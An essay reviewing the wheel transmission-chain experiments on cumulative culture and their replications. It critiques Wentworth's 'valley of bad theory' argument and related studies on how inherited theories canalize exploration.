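# The Valley of Bad Theory: passing on theories and passing on data

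## The wheel experiment and its two repetitions

Cumulative culture is the process by which tools, techniques and knowledge improve as people pass them on, until they are better than anything one person could have devised alone. Bows and kayaks are the usual examples. Researchers disagree about what drives the process. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, good tools come from people's unusual ability to work out causes. According to the rival cultural niche hypothesis, even a simple bow has so many interacting features that bowmakers never fully understand it. On this view, good bows come from small, often poorly understood changes that people keep because they happen to work.

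Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested the disagreement with a wheel, a sloping track and 140 French students, and reported the results in the journal Nature Human Behaviour in 2019, under the title *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. The experiment has readers outside its field because John Wentworth, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, drew on it in October 2018 to argue for a "valley of bad theory", in which people with a poor theory perform worse than both people with no theory and people with a complete one.

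The method was a transmission chain, in which people do the same task one after another and each receives something from the person before. Each person counts as one generation. The wheel was meant to be unfamiliar enough that nobody could rely on what they already knew, and simple enough that the researchers could say exactly what a correct understanding of it would be.

### How the wheel works

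The wheel had four wooden spokes at right angles, with a weight of about 100 grams on each. Each weight could sit at any of 12 positions along its spoke, so the four weights had 12⁴ = 20,736 possible configurations. The wheel rolled on its axle down a pair of rails that sloped down to the right at 14 degrees. It always started with one spoke pointing straight up, so the weights were named by their starting positions (top, right, bottom and left).

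Two properties of a configuration determine how long the descent takes. The first is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the wheel resists being spun. A small weight of mass *m* at distance *r* from the axle contributes *mr*². The innermost position was 6.5 cm from the axle and the outermost 37.3 cm, so a weight at the end of its spoke contributes about 33 times as much as the same weight at the innermost position ((37.3 / 6.5)² ≈ 33, a calculation not in the article). The wheel's total moment of inertia changes by a much smaller factor, because the spokes and hub contribute a fixed amount. Still, a student who understood only this principle would push all four weights in.

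That wheel would be good but not the best, because the second property, the position of the wheel's centre of mass, or balance point, also matters. In an earlier version of the article, Derex and colleagues called this variable "initial potential energy", which makes the mechanics easier to see. If the top weight sits further out than the others, the balance point starts above the axle. As the wheel turns, that weight falls, and the energy of the fall goes into spin. A weight on the right-hand spoke helps by providing leverage from the start, whereas the top weight at rest pulls straight down through the axle and doesn't turn the wheel. But the right-hand weight has only half as far to fall. If the balance point is too far to the left, the wheel tends to roll uphill and doesn't descend.

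Moving a weight out therefore gives the wheel a better start but adds inertia, so the best wheel is a compromise. In a 2025 experiment that gave people theories of known quality, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (*Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*) compared several example wheels. A compact wheel with only its top weight moved out beat a compact balanced one. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex (*The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*) simulated the wheel on a computer and found that the fastest configuration had the top weight at position 5, the right weight at position 3 and the other two at position 1. At position 5 the top weight is 17.7 cm out, where it adds about seven times its minimum inertia, far less than 33 times. Experimenting was risky, because balanced wheels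 always rolled in the simulation but only about 32% of unbalanced ones did.

### The chains in Lille

The students, 70 women and 70 men with an average age of 20, came to the laboratory one at a time. Each set the four weights with sliders on a screen, an experimenter moved the real weights to match, and a computer timed the wheel as it went down the track. Everyone had five trials. For each wheel that reached the bottom, the student earned 3 × (speed − 96) / 64 euros, with speed in metres per hour, plus a bonus of 20 cents, so a wheel at 128 m/h earned €1.70. Students also received what the next person in the chain earned with their first two wheels, which gave them a reason to pass on something useful.

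There were two treatments, each with 14 chains of five students. In the data-only chains, every student after the first saw the previous student's last two configurations and their speeds. In the data-plus-theory chains, every student after the first saw the same kind of data and also read a theory written by the previous student. No chain passed on theory alone. Each theory had to be under 340 characters and begin "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Students were not allowed to report the speed of any particular configuration in their theory, since that would have given the next student a third data point.

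After the five trials, students took a test of understanding. They saw ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. The understanding score is the number of correct answers. Students in the data-plus-theory chains wrote their theories only after this test.

In the data-only chains, the wheels got faster. Their average speed on each student's last trial rose from 123.6 m/h in the first generation to 145.7 m/h in the fifth, or from roughly 29 to 25 seconds per metre. The fastest possible wheel would reach about 154 m/h. The estimated gain was 5.37 m/h per generation, with a 95% credible interval of 1.58 to 9.02. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with the stated probability, given the data and the statistical model. The average understanding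 score stayed about the same, at 4.60 out of ten in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, with an estimated change of −0.04 per generation (−0.34 to 0.25).

The wheels improved because students could see two settings and their speeds, try variations, and go back to what had worked. The procedure itself did not select good wheels, since students passed on their last two regardless of speed. Improving something by varying it and keeping what scores better is called iterative optimization, and it evidently works on this wheel even when people get no better at predicting which of two wheels is faster.

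Adding theories made no noticeable difference to speed. The model's estimate of the treatment effect is 3.52 m/h in favour of the data-plus-theory chains (interval −10.76 to 18.13). Its estimate of the effect of theories on the gain per generation is −2.23 m/h (interval −7.07 to 2.52).

These intervals are too wide to show that the two treatments are equal. The second is consistent with anything from theories eliminating the data-only chains' gain of 5.37 m/h per generation to theories increasing it by almost half. To show that two treatments are equivalent, researchers have to decide how small a difference counts as none and then obtain an interval that fits inside that margin. Fourteen chains per treatment are too few to do this here, partly because the five students in a chain build on one another's wheels, so they are not five independent observations. Time and money determined the sample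 size. The experiment detected no difference in either direction, but a difference large enough to matter may still exist.

Last-generation students who had inherited a theory scored a little higher on understanding than those who had inherited only data. In the model, the score rises by 0.44 points more per generation in the data-plus-theory chains (0.03 to 0.81). I would not rely heavily on this difference.

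In the same model, the data-plus-theory chains also start about a point lower (−1.14, with an interval from −2.54 to 0.31). First-generation students had inherited nothing in either treatment, so part of the rise may be recovery from a low start that was due to chance.

### What students did with the theories they inherited

The averages do not show a pattern that Derex and colleagues found only in exploratory analyses they had not planned in advance. Five raters who did not know the research question sorted the theories by content. Of the 56 that students inherited, 15 concerned inertia, 17 concerned the centre of mass, 6 covered both and 18 covered neither. More than half were therefore partial theories, which were right about one relevant variable but did not mention the other.

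Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. Those who inherited a theory about the centre of mass moved the top and right weights to the ends of their spokes. On the test, each group understood the variable in its theory better than students without a theory did, but understood the other variable worse.

An inherited theory might narrow a student's understanding by directing attention away from evidence about anything else, or by limiting which wheels the student builds, since someone who makes only balanced wheels never sees what an unbalanced one does. To separate these explanations, the researchers went back to the data-only students, who had read no theory. Those who had built only balanced wheels understood inertia better than centre of mass, those who had built only unbalanced wheels showed the reverse, and those who had built both kinds scored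 about equally on each. This favours the second explanation, which the researchers call canalization, meaning that an inherited theory steers exploration towards what it mentions. The evidence is only suggestive, because these students chose their own wheels, and a student who already thought in terms of inertia may have built balanced wheels for that reason.

In this experiment, the gain in understanding one variable roughly cancelled the loss in understanding the other. Derex and colleagues expect the overall effect to be worse in problems with many variables, where a better understanding of one could hardly make up for a poorer understanding of all the rest. They are extrapolating from the wheel, and could not test this with only two variables.

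### The dispute over understanding

The data-only students got about 4.5 pairs right out of ten, compared with the 3.3 expected from guessing among three answers. Their wheels mostly had the centre of mass either on the axle or up and to the right, where it helps. But Derex said of the students in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, "They had no clue about why it works." Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History who had no part in the study, told the magazine that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding, and that learners do not tinker at random.

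Derex and Boyd accept much of this. In 2020 François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, psychologists who hold that cumulative culture depends on "technical reasoning" about physical objects, published an article criticising the cultural account. Derex and Boyd replied in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far* that they had never denied reasoning a role. They had claimed that a technology can improve while its users' level of understanding stays the same. The flat understanding score in the 2019 result is therefore compatible with students reasoning hard and usefully in every generation, as long as the fifth reasons no better than the first.

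Osiurak and Reynaud's group in Lyon had meanwhile found a reason to doubt that the score was flat. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that "no difference" was the wrong answer for all ten pairs. Students who assumed that each of the three answers would be right about equally often might have chosen it a third of the time, and lost those points regardless of what they knew.

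As a rough calculation, if a third of all answers went to "no difference" regardless of knowledge, the test would record only two thirds of any real improvement. The upper end of the 2019 interval, 0.25 points per generation, would then correspond to a real improvement of about 0.38 points, or about one and a half more pairs answered correctly over the four steps from first generation to fifth. The flaw could therefore have hidden a modest rise in understanding, but probably not a steep one.

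The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one, wrote two new tests of 24 items with four options per item and no "no difference" option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. In 2021, Osiurak and colleagues reported in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* that understanding rose along with speed this time. A follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, found the same pattern when people received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. Neither result contradicts the narrower claim that Derex and Boyd defend. Understanding may have produced the increase in speed, or five trials with increasingly better wheels may have taught people how wheels behave.

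A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). They ran three conditions of six chains each. The first followed the same design as the data-plus-theory chains from Lille. In the second, an experimenter also asked people to explain their reasoning as they worked. In the third, people passed on their two best configurations instead of their last two. The team gave the ten-pair test and also scored each written theory from 0 to 4, with up to two points for each variable.

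Wheels got faster in all three conditions. Theory quality rose by about 0.39 points per generation over the first four generations (0.18 to 0.61), and better theories went with faster wheels. Test scores rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed or theory quality. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was the wrong measure, because people practise building wheels but are tested on comparing them. Their result also complicates the Lyon objection, since scores barely rose even though they had removed the "no difference" option and kept the original ten pairs. That option is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the flat test scores in Lille.

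The Gothenburg team also suggest that reading a predecessor's theory improves understanding. Their design cannot establish this, because every condition passed on theories and there was no data-only group to compare with. Two things that both improve down a chain will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. Theory quality also fell in the fifth generation, which the researchers attribute to poor motivation, since those participants knew that nobody would read what they wrote. That explanation is plausible, but the estimated rise excludes the fifth generation.

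All three experiments measure whether understanding rises with performance, which is a poor guide to how much reasoning contributes. Saral and colleagues tested this more directly by varying whether there was anything to understand. They recruited 900 people online for two experiments and put them in transmission chains that passed on only data. Some people worked with a simulated wheel, while others set four unlabelled sliders that followed the same hidden physics. For a last group, the computer had shuffled the payoffs at random among the configurations, so a good setting gave no clue to where a better one might be.

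Payoffs rose over the generations even in the shuffled condition, by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment, where a single trial could earn at most 40 pence. People can therefore improve a design just by keeping lucky finds, even when there is no causal pattern to learn. But people using the sliders with the physics intact earned about 11 pence more per trial than people in the shuffled condition. Some of this difference arose because beginners like symmetrical settings, and symmetrical wheels always roll. In the second experiment, the researchers removed this initial advantage by making one weight heavier and rewarding slow wheels, and the difference shrank to about 3.9 pence (1.83 to 5.95).

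Participants who knew that the task involved a wheel and watched it roll did not do detectably better in either experiment than those who had only the sliders. In the second experiment, having a pattern to exploit helped mainly in the first three generations. Saral and colleagues propose that people form rough causal models, which help a beginner find the right region of the design space but are too coarse to help them choose between the good wheels there.

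## Wentworth's argument and the objections to it

John Wentworth (2018), in *The Valley of Bad Theory*, read the experiment as a warning against amateur theorizing. His post came out on 6 October 2018, about six months before the journal article. The argument has four steps:

1. People can improve a design by iterative optimization without coming to understand it.
2. Passing on theories can make both understanding and performance worse.
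3. A complete theory would beat both, because anyone with undergraduate mechanics can work out how the wheel behaves and go straight to the best configuration.
4. There is therefore a valley between having no theory and having a complete one, and people who theorize badly should drop their theories and iterate.

The valley is a claim about performance. Let *q* be the quality of someone's theory, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and let *P*(*q*) be the speed of the wheels that person builds. A valley exists if, for some *q* in between, *P*(*q*) is lower than both *P*(0) and *P*(1). The weaker claim that bad theories distort people's understanding can be true without a valley, since someone who is wrong about why a wheel is fast may still build a fast one.

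### Improvement without understanding

Wentworth is right about the first step, that improvement doesn't require understanding. The best evidence for it appeared years after the post, in experiments by Saral and colleagues that PNAS Nexus published in 2026. Earnings rose over the generations even in the chains with shuffled payoffs, where a good setting stayed good but nobody could learn anything from it about other settings.

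People without a theory may not do as well as Wentworth supposes. Participants whose payoffs followed the wheel's physics earned more than those whose payoffs were shuffled, and they had most of that advantage from the start. Their gain per generation was not detectably larger. The estimated difference was 0.37 pence in the first experiment (−0.69 to 1.41) and 0.05 pence in the second (−0.57 to 0.66). Saral and colleagues attribute the early advantage to rough causal models, but some of it may not require reasoning. On the real wheel, a small change to a good configuration often gives another good one, so even someone making blind adjustments would benefit. Shuffling the payoffs removes that benefit as well as any pattern to reason about.

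The students in the data-only chains in Lille are also a poor example of people with no theory. They inherited none, but they could form their own, and they predicted wheel speeds better than chance. The experiment varied whether students received someone else's written theory, so it can inform advice about what to pass on, but it provides little evidence about whether people should give up theorizing.

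### The error about performance

Wentworth writes that "the data-only groups performed better" than the groups that also passed on theories, but Derex and colleagues found no noticeable difference. Ben Pace pointed this out in the highest-rated comment under the post, while agreeing that it is often wise to spread observations instead of theories. Pace's summary that the two groups were "equally good" is slightly too strong, because the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

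Wentworth says that the data-only groups did better and uses two passages from the preprint to explain why. According to these passages, students who had inherited a partial theory had a lopsided understanding, possibly because they built mostly one kind of wheel.

Neither passage is about speed. Wentworth's conclusion about performance also requires that students with a lopsided understanding build slower wheels, and there is little reason to expect that on this task. A theory about inertia leads to compact, balanced wheels, which are fairly fast and reliably reach the bottom. Students also saw the speed of every wheel they built, and could return to the two configurations they had inherited if the theory led them to slower ones. The paragraph Wentworth quotes from goes on to call the effect of inherited theories on exploration "performance-neutral".

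The preprint did make the mistake easy. Just before giving the results of the data-plus-theory chains, it predicts that incorrect theories would stop people from noticing relevant variables and so harm their performance. Its abstract says that inherited theories have "negative downstream effects" on understanding, though the published abstract drops "negative". A hurried reader could mistake the prediction for a finding, or a loss of understanding for a loss of speed. But the preprint also gave the correct result, and Max Beilby had already reported it in September 2018. His account of the preprint in Darwinian Business, *We don’t need to understand how technology works for it to evolve*, states that average speed rose at a similar rate with and without theories.

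Another commenter, Sunny from QAD, traced the error to the paragraph about skewed understanding, and took it to mean that students who inherited a wrong theory did worse on the test. This reading is also not quite right, because the theories were partial and the students' gains on one variable offset their losses on the other.

Correcting the error removes Wentworth's evidence for a valley but doesn't show that there is no valley. The data-plus-theory chains contained a mixture of partial, full and irrelevant theories. Some may have slowed students down while others helped, leaving the average roughly unchanged. Testing this requires an experiment in which the researchers choose the theories, as Derex and colleagues later did.

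### What a complete theory involves

Wentworth's claim about undergraduate mechanics is correct, and the calculation shows why a partial theory is so tempting. Let *a* be the radius of the axle, *M* the mass of the whole wheel, *m* the mass of each weight and *I* the moment of inertia. Let *r* with a subscript be a weight's distance from the axle (T for top, R for right, B for bottom, L for left). When the wheel has turned through an angle *φ* and is spinning at a rate *ω*, conservation of energy gives, to a good approximation:

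½(*I* + *Ma*²)*ω*² = *Mgaφ* sin 14° + *mg*[(*r*_T − *r*_B)(1 − cos *φ*) + (*r*_R − *r*_L) sin *φ*]

The left side is the energy of motion. The first term on the right is the energy the wheel gains by moving down the slope, and the bracket is the energy it gains or loses as the weights change height relative to the axle. The formula leaves out friction and a small correction for the way the off-centre weights move as the wheel rolls. Solving for *ω* and adding up the time spent at each angle gives the time of descent.

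Someone who looks only at the left side will see that a smaller *I* means a faster spin, and will push every weight in. That makes the four distances equal, so the bracket is zero. Moving the top weight out gives an advantage only when *r*_T is larger than *r*_B, and the best distance depends on the numbers, because moving the weight out also increases *I*. Saral and colleagues built a simulation that essentially repeats this calculation for all 20,736 configurations, so they could identify the fastest wheel without trial and error.

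No student in Lille had a theory of this kind. Six inherited a written theory that mentioned both variables, but even a good one gave only the direction in which to move the weights, not the distance. An example from Derex and colleagues recommends keeping the weights balanced and close to the axle, with the top and right ones "slightly farther away", but doesn't specify how much farther. The experiment therefore never measured the high ground on the far side of Wentworth's valley, which is inferred from physics.

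Its height also depends on how long the people without a theory have been iterating. A person who could calculate the best configuration would reach about 154 m/h on the first trial. On their last trial, students in the data-only chains averaged about 30 m/h less than that in the first generation, but only about 8 m/h less in the fifth.

Derex and colleagues asked students whether they had a background in physics or engineering, and found that it made no difference to their understanding scores. This counts against the idea that people with the relevant education will have the complete theory ready to use. It doesn't count against the mathematics, since a session lasted about 20 minutes and nobody asked students to calculate anything.

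Wentworth conceded in the comments that he expected many people who know physics to start by assuming that only the moment of inertia matters, and to overlook the weights' starting positions. He suggested that they try a few random configurations, calculate how fast each should go and compare the predictions with the results. They would quickly see from the mismatch that something was missing. This is good advice, but it weakens the contrast in his post, because someone with a partial theory can get past its errors by testing it against data, without having to abandon it first.

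### Inventing a theory and inheriting one

John Maxwell objected that the post treats applying a theory and inventing one as the same skill. A student who has taken a mechanics course can apply a good theory that someone else invented. Inventing one requires noticing where existing theories fail, and Maxwell thinks that people who trust a theory too much lose that ability. He quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on "theory-induced blindness", the difficulty of seeing a theory's flaws once you have accepted it and begun to think with it.

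Maxwell's distinction creates a problem for the post's second step. Undergraduate mechanics is a theory that people pass on, so the best outcome in Wentworth's argument depends on the practice that he says can make things worse. The outcome must therefore depend on which theories people pass on and how readily the recipients test them. Wentworth agreed with Maxwell, and added that the wheel is a poor example of theory-building because physicists solved it long ago. He offered Elinor Ostrom's Nobel prize-winning work in economics as a better example. As he describes it, she began with how people solve commons problems in practice and asked whether their solutions made economic sense.

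sirjackholland doubted that the experiment shows anything surprising about amateurs. It took a community of specialists years to develop mechanics, so a few novices will not rebuild it in a short experiment, and any theory they produce will be poor. He wanted to see the same comparison on a problem simple enough for a group to solve completely. This is a strong objection to generalizing from the wheel to all amateur theorizing. It has less force against a narrower version of Wentworth's advice, for people who face a complicated system and have little time. Nor did students need to rebuild mechanics to improve on a partial theory. They needed only to notice that two things mattered, and a few of them did.

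A theory can also widen a search. Another commenter, Unnamed, pointed out that someone who hears that a variable matters can start to vary it, which is hard to do without being told if there are too many variables or if nobody has recognized this one. The benefit depends on using the theory without fully believing it. The wheel task offers little of this benefit, because the four sliders already show people everything they can change. Even so, Saral and colleagues found a similar effect. First-generation participants who knew that they were adjusting a wheel tried more unbalanced configurations at first, mostly in the direction that helps, and explored more broadly than those who saw only unlabelled sliders. Their vague ideas about wheels had not narrowed their search, but the broader search did not detectably increase their earnings.

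An anecdote from Bucky gives some support to Wentworth's advice. Bucky's engineering team spent months on a motor that kept failing a test it should have passed according to their calculations. The test engineers, who had long practical experience, kept saying that the test seemed too harsh. They were right, because someone had entered a wrong input in one of the calculations. The episode is a reason to take practical experience seriously when it conflicts with a model, but a weaker reason to do without models, since the team's mistake was in an input and they could correct it.

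renato raised the question of time. He took the wheel to stand for problems that have no established theory, and compared them to a game in which players must guess the hidden rule behind a sequence of numbers. Someone who only wants sequences that fit the rule can succeed quickly by trial and error. Someone who looks for the rule will be slower, but after many games may find a method that works for all of them. He expected theory to pay in the long term, provided that people are willing to abandon the theories they invent or inherit.

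The later wheel experiments do not settle this. In the second experiment by Saral and colleagues, the advantage of having a causal pattern to exploit came mainly in the first three generations, which might suggest that theory helps early and then stops helping. But their participants all worked on one fixed problem, so the experiment did not test renato's long run, which consists of many different problems.

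### When a theory repays its cost

A year after the valley post, Wentworth made the number of problems central to his argument. *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019), which links back to that post, compares two ways of improving something. One is a black-box method, which adjusts the inputs and keeps what works. The other is to build a gears-level model, which describes the parts inside the system and how they interact. According to a definition by Wentworth, quoted on LessWrong's page for the term *gears level*, such a model makes predictions about the inside of the system that could be false even if the model predicted all the visible behaviour correctly.

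His first example is a maze. Most people solve a maze by trying paths and backing out of dead ends. They could instead look for a long chain of walls with a single opening, since any route from one side of the chain to the other must go through that opening. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so it isn't worth doing for a single attempt, but it saves time on every later attempt if someone has to solve the same maze repeatedly with different starting points and exits.

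Wentworth gives no formula for when a model is worth building, but it is easy to write one. Suppose a model takes effort *C* to build, and each new problem takes effort *b* to solve by trial and error and *g* with the model. Building the model then saves effort if there are more than *C* / (*b* − *g*) problems to solve. If *g* is at least *b*, it never saves effort. The students in Lille had one wheel, one ramp and five trials, so they had little reason to develop a theory.

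If the wheel or the ramp had changed, they would have had to start again, but the mechanics would have stayed the same. The experiments by Saral and colleagues show how far the best settings can move. With equal weights and a reward for speed, the best positions for the top, right, bottom and left weights were 5, 3, 1 and 1. When the researchers made the right-hand weight twice as heavy, shortened the track and rewarded slow wheels, the best positions became 11, 6, 12 and 8. The same physics produces both sets of positions, but knowing the first set doesn't help with the second task.

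This argument is stronger than the one about the valley because it doesn't depend on bad theories doing harm. In the 2019 post, Wentworth uses the wheel only to show that people can improve a design without understanding it, and does not repeat the claim that data-only groups did better. In 2018 the advice depended on how good a person was at theorizing, while in 2019 it depends mainly on how often the person will use the result. People can also combine theory with iteration. Circuit designers, for example, can start from a design based on theory and let an iterative optimizer improve it.

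Wentworth also predicted that people would be more likely to understand the wheel if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels and ramps. The closest test so far is a fishing task in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025), which divided 1,093 people into 12 groups of six generations each. Participants chose baits, saw which fish they caught and could then edit the advice they had received before it went to the next generation. The computer favoured advice from people who had chosen well. Each kind of fish kept its value throughout, and each bait caught one kind 90% of the time. In half the groups, the baits switched fish between generations without the participants being told, and in the rest the baits did not change.

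By the last generation, 95.5% of messages in the stable groups mentioned baits and 23.6% mentioned fish. In the changing groups, 78.7% mentioned fish, and the odds that a message described a causal relationship were about 3.8 times as high as in the stable groups (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 11.2). This is broadly consistent with Wentworth's prediction, although the experiment measured what people wrote, not how well they understood the task. Each person also fished under only one set of conditions, whereas Wentworth's prediction was about people who solve many versions of a problem themselves.

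The extra causal information did not produce a detectable improvement. Bait choices improved over the generations in the stable groups, but Roberts-Gaal and colleagues found no clear gain in the changing ones, perhaps because the causal messages were often out of date. Advice about which fish were valuable stayed true, but an accurate account of which bait caught them was wrong a generation later. Wentworth's condition therefore needs qualifying. A causal model can be worth the effort over many problems only if it describes something that stays the same from one problem to the next, as the laws of mechanics do when someone changes the ramp.

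## What an inherited theory does to the person who receives it

Advice about baits misled people in the fishing experiment because the baits had changed. Inheriting a theory about something that never changes, such as the wheel, can also alter how people search. They may try fewer things, or try just as many in a different place. Canalization concerns where people search and can happen whether or not they explore less, so researchers have to measure where people search separately from how much they explore.

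### Searching less and searching elsewhere

The best-known evidence that teaching reduces exploration comes from preschoolers. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 children in a science museum a toy built from coloured pipes. It squeaked, lit up, played notes and held a reversing mirror, but none of these four functions was obvious. An experimenter told 25 of the children that she would show them how her toy worked, then pulled a tube to make it squeak. For the others, she either gave the same lesson but broke off straight afterwards, made the toy squeak as if by accident, or demonstrated nothing. Each child then played alone.

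The taught children found an average of 0.72 of the three remaining functions, compared with 1.15 to 1.3 in the other groups. The taught children also tried fewer kinds of action (4.0, against 5.3 to 6.15) and played for less time.

Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as a sensible inference from what the teacher left out. Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to squeak only or to squeak and light up. An accidental squeak is no evidence about the light, so the odds stay even. But a helpful teacher who knew about the light would probably have shown it. If she chooses each demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would make the child believe the truth, she shows the squeak alone one time in three when the light exists, and always when it doesn't. A child who reasons this way after seeing only the squeak puts the probability that there is no light at 3/4. If the teacher takes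 that inference into account, and the child takes this into account in turn, the probability rises to 5/6, and further rounds of this reasoning push it towards certainty.

The account predicts that teaching should have less effect when the lesson was meant for someone with different knowledge. In a second experiment, with 64 children, those taught directly found an average of 0.50 further functions, and those who overheard another child being taught found a similar number, 0.75. Those who overheard their parent being taught found 1.31.

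Who makes the discovery also matters. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, let some children find a first function of a similar toy themselves before an adult told them, "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children then tried 5.75 kinds of action on average, compared with 4.44 among children who had watched the adult demonstrate the function. Only the demonstration group explored reliably less than children given no instruction. However, a different analysis of the same data found that instruction reduced the variety of actions overall, so the distinction between the two groups is not entirely clear.

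Derex and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that counting functions can miss some exploration. A child who spends longer on the squeaker may be learning how to change its tone or loudness. Bonawitz and colleagues would have missed this because they counted seven pulls on the tube as one kind of action. In their first experiment, the taught children did stop playing sooner, but playing time did not differ reliably between groups in their second experiment or in the study by Zsoldos and Király.

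### Four theories about one wheel

The wheel is better suited to separating the two effects, because researchers can see which configurations each person tried. In 2025, Derex and colleagues recruited 200 people in Lille and divided them into five groups of 40. Everyone chose a first configuration and wrote a theory before seeing the wheel roll. Four groups then read a theory from the earlier experiment, while the fifth received nothing. No group received anyone else's configurations or speeds, so this experiment, unlike the 2019 chains, tested theories without data.

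Everyone could then change their first configuration. They had five trials and saw the speed and payment after each, then had a bonus trial at triple pay. Before seeing its result, they wrote their theory again and earned up to €1 for its accuracy.

| Theory received | What it recommended | Share who wrote that theory at the end (share in the group given no theory) | Balanced and unbalanced wheels tried | Bonus-trial earnings relative to no theory (95% credible interval) |
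|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All weights close to the axle, the top one slightly further out | 45% (0%) | 1.16 and 3.65 | +€0.92 (0.00 to 1.85) |
| Inertia only | All weights close to the axle | 63% (43%) | 3.05 and 1.60 | +€0.93 (0.00 to 1.86) |
| Centre of mass only | Top and right weights further out than bottom and left | 45% (18%) | 0.95 and 3.85 | −€0.63 (−1.55 to 0.28) |
| Misleading | Horizontal weights closer in than vertical ones | 30% (0%) | 3.09 and 1.60 | −€0.22 (−1.16 to 0.70) |

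People did not reliably distinguish good theories from bad ones when they received them. Of those who read the correct theory, 43% changed their first configuration, compared with 35% of those who read the misleading theory and 15% of those who read nothing. The difference between the two theory groups was well within the margin of error.

Some people also kept the theories they received. Nobody in the group that received no theory wrote the correct one, before or after the five trials, but 45% of those who received it did. Nobody in the no-theory group wrote the misleading theory either, compared with 30% of those who received it. But many people kept only part of the correct theory. Of those who received it, 20% ended with a theory about inertia alone and another 20% with one about the centre of mass alone.

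Inheriting a theory barely changed how much people explored. Those without one tried an average of 4.75 different configurations in five trials, and none of the other groups differed reliably from this. The two partial theories did steer people towards the same kinds of wheel as in 2019, so they canalized the search without detectably reducing exploration. But people had little reason to repeat a wheel in only five trials, and in a longer session, some theories might lead people to stop searching sooner.

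The misleading theory's survival is surprising, because everyone received accurate feedback and earned more for faster wheels. In a simpler choice task that Derex and colleagues cite for comparison, people tended to drop an inherited solution once they had found one that paid better. A theory is harder to drop because it affects which alternatives a person tries. Wheels with the horizontal weights closer in differ in speed, so someone who tries only those wheels will still see improvement and have no reason to suspect the theory. Average earnings rose over the trials in all five groups.

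Explaining this may not require the inference that Bonawitz and colleagues attribute to children. The participants knew that their theory came from someone who had only done the same task before them, so they had less reason than the children did to assume that it covered everything. Derex and colleagues suggest instead that a theory shapes how people represent the problem, and so which features they think to vary.

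### Earnings and the valley

Wentworth's valley requires an incomplete theory to do harm, but the inertia theory helped. It raised earnings on the bonus trial by about €0.93, as much as the correct theory did, although both intervals start at zero, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The groups that received these two theories also did better in an analysis of all the trials.

The centre-of-mass theory is the best candidate for a partial theory that is worse than none. Its estimated effect is a loss of €0.63, but the interval runs from a loss of €1.55 to a gain of €0.28. The misleading theory had no reliable effect on the bonus trial either. Derex and colleagues report that people who received it improved more slowly, but the interval for that difference (−0.12 to 0.01) also includes zero. Before the experiment, they predicted that both partial theories would help and the misleading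 one would do harm, but only the prediction that the inertia theory would help held up. The results therefore rule out the idea that every partial theory is worse than none, but leave open whether the centre-of-mass theory is.

The results also suggest that a single scale of theory quality is too simple, because a theory's effect depends on which wheels it leads people to build. Each partial theory covers one of the two relevant variables, so the two should sit at about the same point on the scale, yet their estimated effects have opposite signs.

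People with the centre-of-mass theory were more likely to build wheels that failed to complete their first turn. The theory favours moving the top and right weights outwards but gives no reason to stop, because it leaves out the inertia that each step outwards adds. The energy formula given earlier shows a second problem. With those two weights at the ends of their spokes and the other two fully in, the wheel speeds up as the outer weights fall, then slows as they rise again. Between three quarters of a turn and a full turn, the weights' combined centre of mass is higher than it was at the start. At the worst point, the extra energy needed would lift one of the 100-gram weights about 13 cm. The wheel stalls if the slope has not supplied enough energy by then.

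A wheel with only its top weight moved out avoids this problem, since that weight can never rise above its starting position relative to the axle. The correct theory recommends this kind of wheel. People who received that theory also built mostly unbalanced wheels, but of a safer kind.

### Two variables and many

In the 2019 chains, canalization did not appear to reduce speed, and the researchers explained this by gains on one variable offsetting losses on the other. This explanation somewhat hastily infers effects on speed from effects on understanding. The 2025 results suggest another way the average could have stayed flat. About as many of the 2019 students inherited a theory about inertia as inherited one about the centre of mass. If inertia theories helped and centre-of-mass theories hurt by roughly the amounts estimated in 2025, the effects would nearly cancel across the two groups,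 even though individual students gained or lost speed. This is speculative, because the 2019 students also inherited two configurations with their speeds, which may have protected them from a poor theory.

The researchers expected canalization to do more harm when there are many variables, though they did not test this. To see why it might, suppose a theory improves understanding of its own variable by *g* and reduces understanding of each of the others by *l*. With *n* variables, the net effect is *g* − (*n* − 1)*l*. If *g* and *l* are equal, this is zero for two variables and −8*g* for ten.

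But *l* would probably change. Someone with five trials, ten variables and no theory will learn very little about most of the variables, so they have less understanding to lose by inheriting a theory. The theory might even help by giving them one variable to work on properly. The loss should be larger when people have enough time to learn about the other variables but the theory keeps them from doing so.

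Derex and colleagues give an engineering example that fits their expectation. Early designers of aircraft gas turbines attached each blade to its disc close to the inner end of the part exposed to hot gas. Heat passed into the disc, so engineers had to make the disc from a steel that was dense, expensive and less reliable than the alternatives. Moving the attachment point further from the hot gas solved the problem, but engineers took almost a decade to do this. The example illustrates how long an arbitrary choice can last among experts, but it doesn't show how often this happens or that an inherited theory was to blame.

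### Inheriting a solution or a rule

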